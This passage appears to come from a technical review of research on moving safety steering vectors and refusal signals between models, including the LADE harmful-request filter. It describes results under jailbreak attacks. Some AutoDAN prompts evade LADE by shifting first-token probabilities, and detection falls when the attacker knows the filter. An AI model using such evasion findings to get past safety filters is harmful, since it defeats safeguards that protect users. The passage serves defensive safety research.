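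In tests on Flux1-Schnell, using larger Llama and Mistral models as the source preserved the images better but left more of them unsafe, while using a larger Qwen model made almost no difference.

### One vector for each kind of harm, and video

Poppi and colleagues also computed a separate vector for each of the six categories and mapped each one. Using the vector for the prompt's true category produced fewer unsafe images than using the single vector, and the images matched their captions about as well. A deployed system would need a classifier to choose the category, and its mistakes would reduce the benefit.

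Averaging all six vectors helped less, which isn't surprising. If the categories have equal numbers of pairs and the map is a rotation, the average of the six mapped vectors equals the single mapped vector. Only the version that selects a category tests whether directions for particular harms carry over. Applying the wrong category's vector as a comparison would make that test stronger.

They also steered the encoder of the video generator Wan2.2 and checked four frames from each of 286 videos. With Llama's rotated direction, the unsafe rate fell from about 75% to 7%. But the 75% was measured while steering towards unsafe content at a strength of −3. If that steering raised the unsafe rate as intended, the drop from the unsteered rate is smaller.

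### What fitting on benign text can establish

Fitting the map on benign text largely removes the risk that the map itself supplies the target's safety direction, as happened in some of the steering experiments between text models. Suppose each benign text has the same embedding in two models, but an unsafe change moves a text by (0, 1) in the source and (1, 0) in the target. The map fitted on benign text leaves every vector unchanged, including (0, 1), which is perpendicular to the target's direction, so the transfer fails. With benign fitting, a successful transfer means that the relationship between the two models on ordinary text also holds for unsafe text.

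The roughly 21,600 texts used for fitting also outnumber Llama's coordinates by about five to one. These benign texts can still describe violence, because Wikipedia has articles on wars and murders, and those articles could help determine where the map places such content. This is a reasonable way to learn the map, but it makes the test less strict than using only captions of harmless photos.

The direction may also represent what a picture shows rather than whether it is harmful. The pairs differ in visible content, such as blood, and the same method removed Taylor Swift and Adidas shoes from example images. The Flux models' encoder, T5-XXL, isn't a chatbot, so it has no refusal behavior to share with Llama. The result is therefore much stronger evidence for a shared representation of violent and sexual content than for a shared tendency to refuse.

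As with probes, transferring a direction saves little work when the labelled examples are available. The encoder takes text as input, so a developer can compute the encoder's own direction by running the 1,000 pairs through it, without generating any unsafe images.

### Vectors that act on images themselves

Testing whether text and images share directions requires adding a vector derived from text to the hidden states of image tokens. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (Zeng, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) did this in three models that generate both text and images with the same weights. It used everyday concepts such as emotion and size instead of safety. In the middle layers of the UniAR model, vectors from text had 84% of the effect of vectors from images. Vectors for left and right almost always failed.

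In UniAR, the average happy image was over ten times closer to the average sad image than to the average happy sentence. Yet the happy-minus-sad vectors from text and images had a cosine similarity of 0.47. Text and images can therefore lie far apart and still have similar directions for the same concept.

The gap between text and images does matter when researchers use a text direction to score an image. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026) applied refusal directions from text to five models that can read images. Image inputs generally shifted the models towards refusal, so simple steering made them refuse safe images too. Subtracting the average hidden state for randomly coloured images corrected this. The models' refusal rates for describing unsafe images rose from 0.2–22.9% to 43.3–78.5%, while their refusal rates for safe images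 stayed at or below 10.3%. Without the correction, one model refused 99.2% of the safe images.

These two studies reuse a direction within one model. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) comes closer to combining transfer between models with transfer from text to images. It used maps fitted on neutral faces or ordinary photographs to transfer emotion vectors from text in one model to the image tokens of another. This worked in the four pairings that included Ministral-3, even though the transferred vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.18 to 0.29 with the target model's own vectors. A similar experiment with harm would test transfer much more fully than steering a text encoder does.

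### A safeguard based on the first word of a reply

*Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes LADE, a filter for harmful requests that needs only a chatbot's output probabilities. "Dark knowledge" means the information in a model's probabilities beyond its single most likely answer. Hu, Piet and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity Detection for Free*, had already detected toxic prompts from the scores for the first token of the reply. LADE adds a way to reuse the choice of tokens in other models.

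1. Give Llama-3-8B a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and record the probability of every possible first token. Keep the 500 tokens whose average probability differs most between the two sets, in either direction.
2. Find the matching tokens in the model to protect. If its tokenizer splits a word, use the first meaningful piece.
3. Run harmful requests through the protected model. Record its probabilities for the matched tokens, scaled to add up to 1.
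4. Do the same for each new request. Block it if its average distance to the five nearest harmful requests is below a threshold set from those harmful requests.

About a fifth of the 500 tokens share a match with another token. Counting the same probability several times would distort the distances, so the less likely tokens get less weight. Suppose "danger" and "dangerous" are both matched to "danger", and their average probabilities on harmless requests in Llama were 0.004 and 0.001. "Danger" keeps its full weight, and "dangerous" gets a quarter because its average probability was a quarter as high. If the protected model gives "danger" a probability of 0.02, the two entries are 0.02 and 0.005 before scaling.

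The researchers used each of six models to choose the tokens for protecting each of the six, including itself. Accuracy averaged 96.6% over the 36 combinations, compared with 89.3% with neither correction for differences between tokenizers. They chose the threshold that did best on the evaluation data, so these figures may be slightly too high.

The next table uses Llama-3-8B's tokens throughout. It shows how many of 304 jailbreak prompts got a harmful answer and what percentage of 100 harmless JailbreakBench requests LADE blocked.

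| Protected model | Harmful answers, no defence | Harmful answers, LADE | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 34 | 11 | 2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 17 | 12 | 1% |
| Qwen2-7B | 103 | 10 | 22% |
| Qwen3-8B | 88 | 29 | 9% |
| Gemma-7B | 237 | 79 | 9% |
| Mistral-7B | 183 | 11 | 28% |

LADE clearly helps most of these models, but the counts with and without it are not exactly comparable. Under one attack, PAIR, harmful answers from Llama-3-8B rose from 5 to 11 with LADE. A filter can't increase the number of harmful answers if the prompts and replies stay the same, so the prompts or replies probably differed between runs.

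### What LADE carries to another model

LADE transfers only the list of 500 tokens and the weights for duplicates from one model to another. Lee and colleagues describe the signals as a shared direction, but the tokens have no signs and so don't define one, because the selection ignores whether harm makes a token more or less likely. LADE doesn't transfer a score either, since the protected model produces the probabilities, the harmful examples and the threshold. In this report's terms, LADE is re-extraction with a shared list of features.

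The exact choice of tokens may matter less than the size of the list suggests. Choosing them using only the 19 harmful requests that Llama had not refused left 87.8% of the list unchanged and hardly affected accuracy. The distance also depends on squared differences in probability, so very unlikely tokens barely affect it. In three models, LADE made the same decision on 6,998 of 6,999 requests when it was given only the 20 most likely tokens.

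The signal includes more than the wording of refusals. With tokens from standard refusal phrases alone, accuracy was 71% for Qwen2-7B and 76% for Mistral-7B, and adding LADE's tokens raised it to 97% and 91%. The signal also depends on safety training. LADE's accuracy was 94% for the chat version of Gemma-7B but 68% for the base version, where it caught none of the harmful requests in AdvBench.

On Gemma-7B, 41 of 50 prompts from an attack called AutoDAN got harmful answers despite LADE, because they moved the first-token probabilities away from those of the stored harmful requests. On Mistral-7B, LADE blocked 82 of 500 ordinary Alpaca requests. On Llama-3-8B, it detected all 50 prompts, but only 24 when the attacker knew how it worked. The best of four separate safety classifiers caught only 11 under a similar attack.

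The two methods therefore need different things from a new model:

| | Poppi and colleagues | LADE |
|---|---|---|
| What moves | A direction | A list of tokens with weights |
| Harmful examples run through the new model | None | A few hundred requests |
| Benign text run through the new model | 27,000 texts | None |
| Access | Hidden states of the encoder | Probabilities of about 20 first tokens |
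| Safety training in the new model | Apparently unnecessary | Necessary |
| Main failures | Spoiled images, weaker transfer from Qwen3.5 to Flux | Some jailbreaks, blocked harmless requests |

LADE could test transfer with a small change to its filter, which would compare a request in the new model with harmful requests recorded in Llama-3-8B. This comparison is possible because the matched tokens give every model the same 500 coordinates. If this worked, the new model would not need to process any harmful examples.
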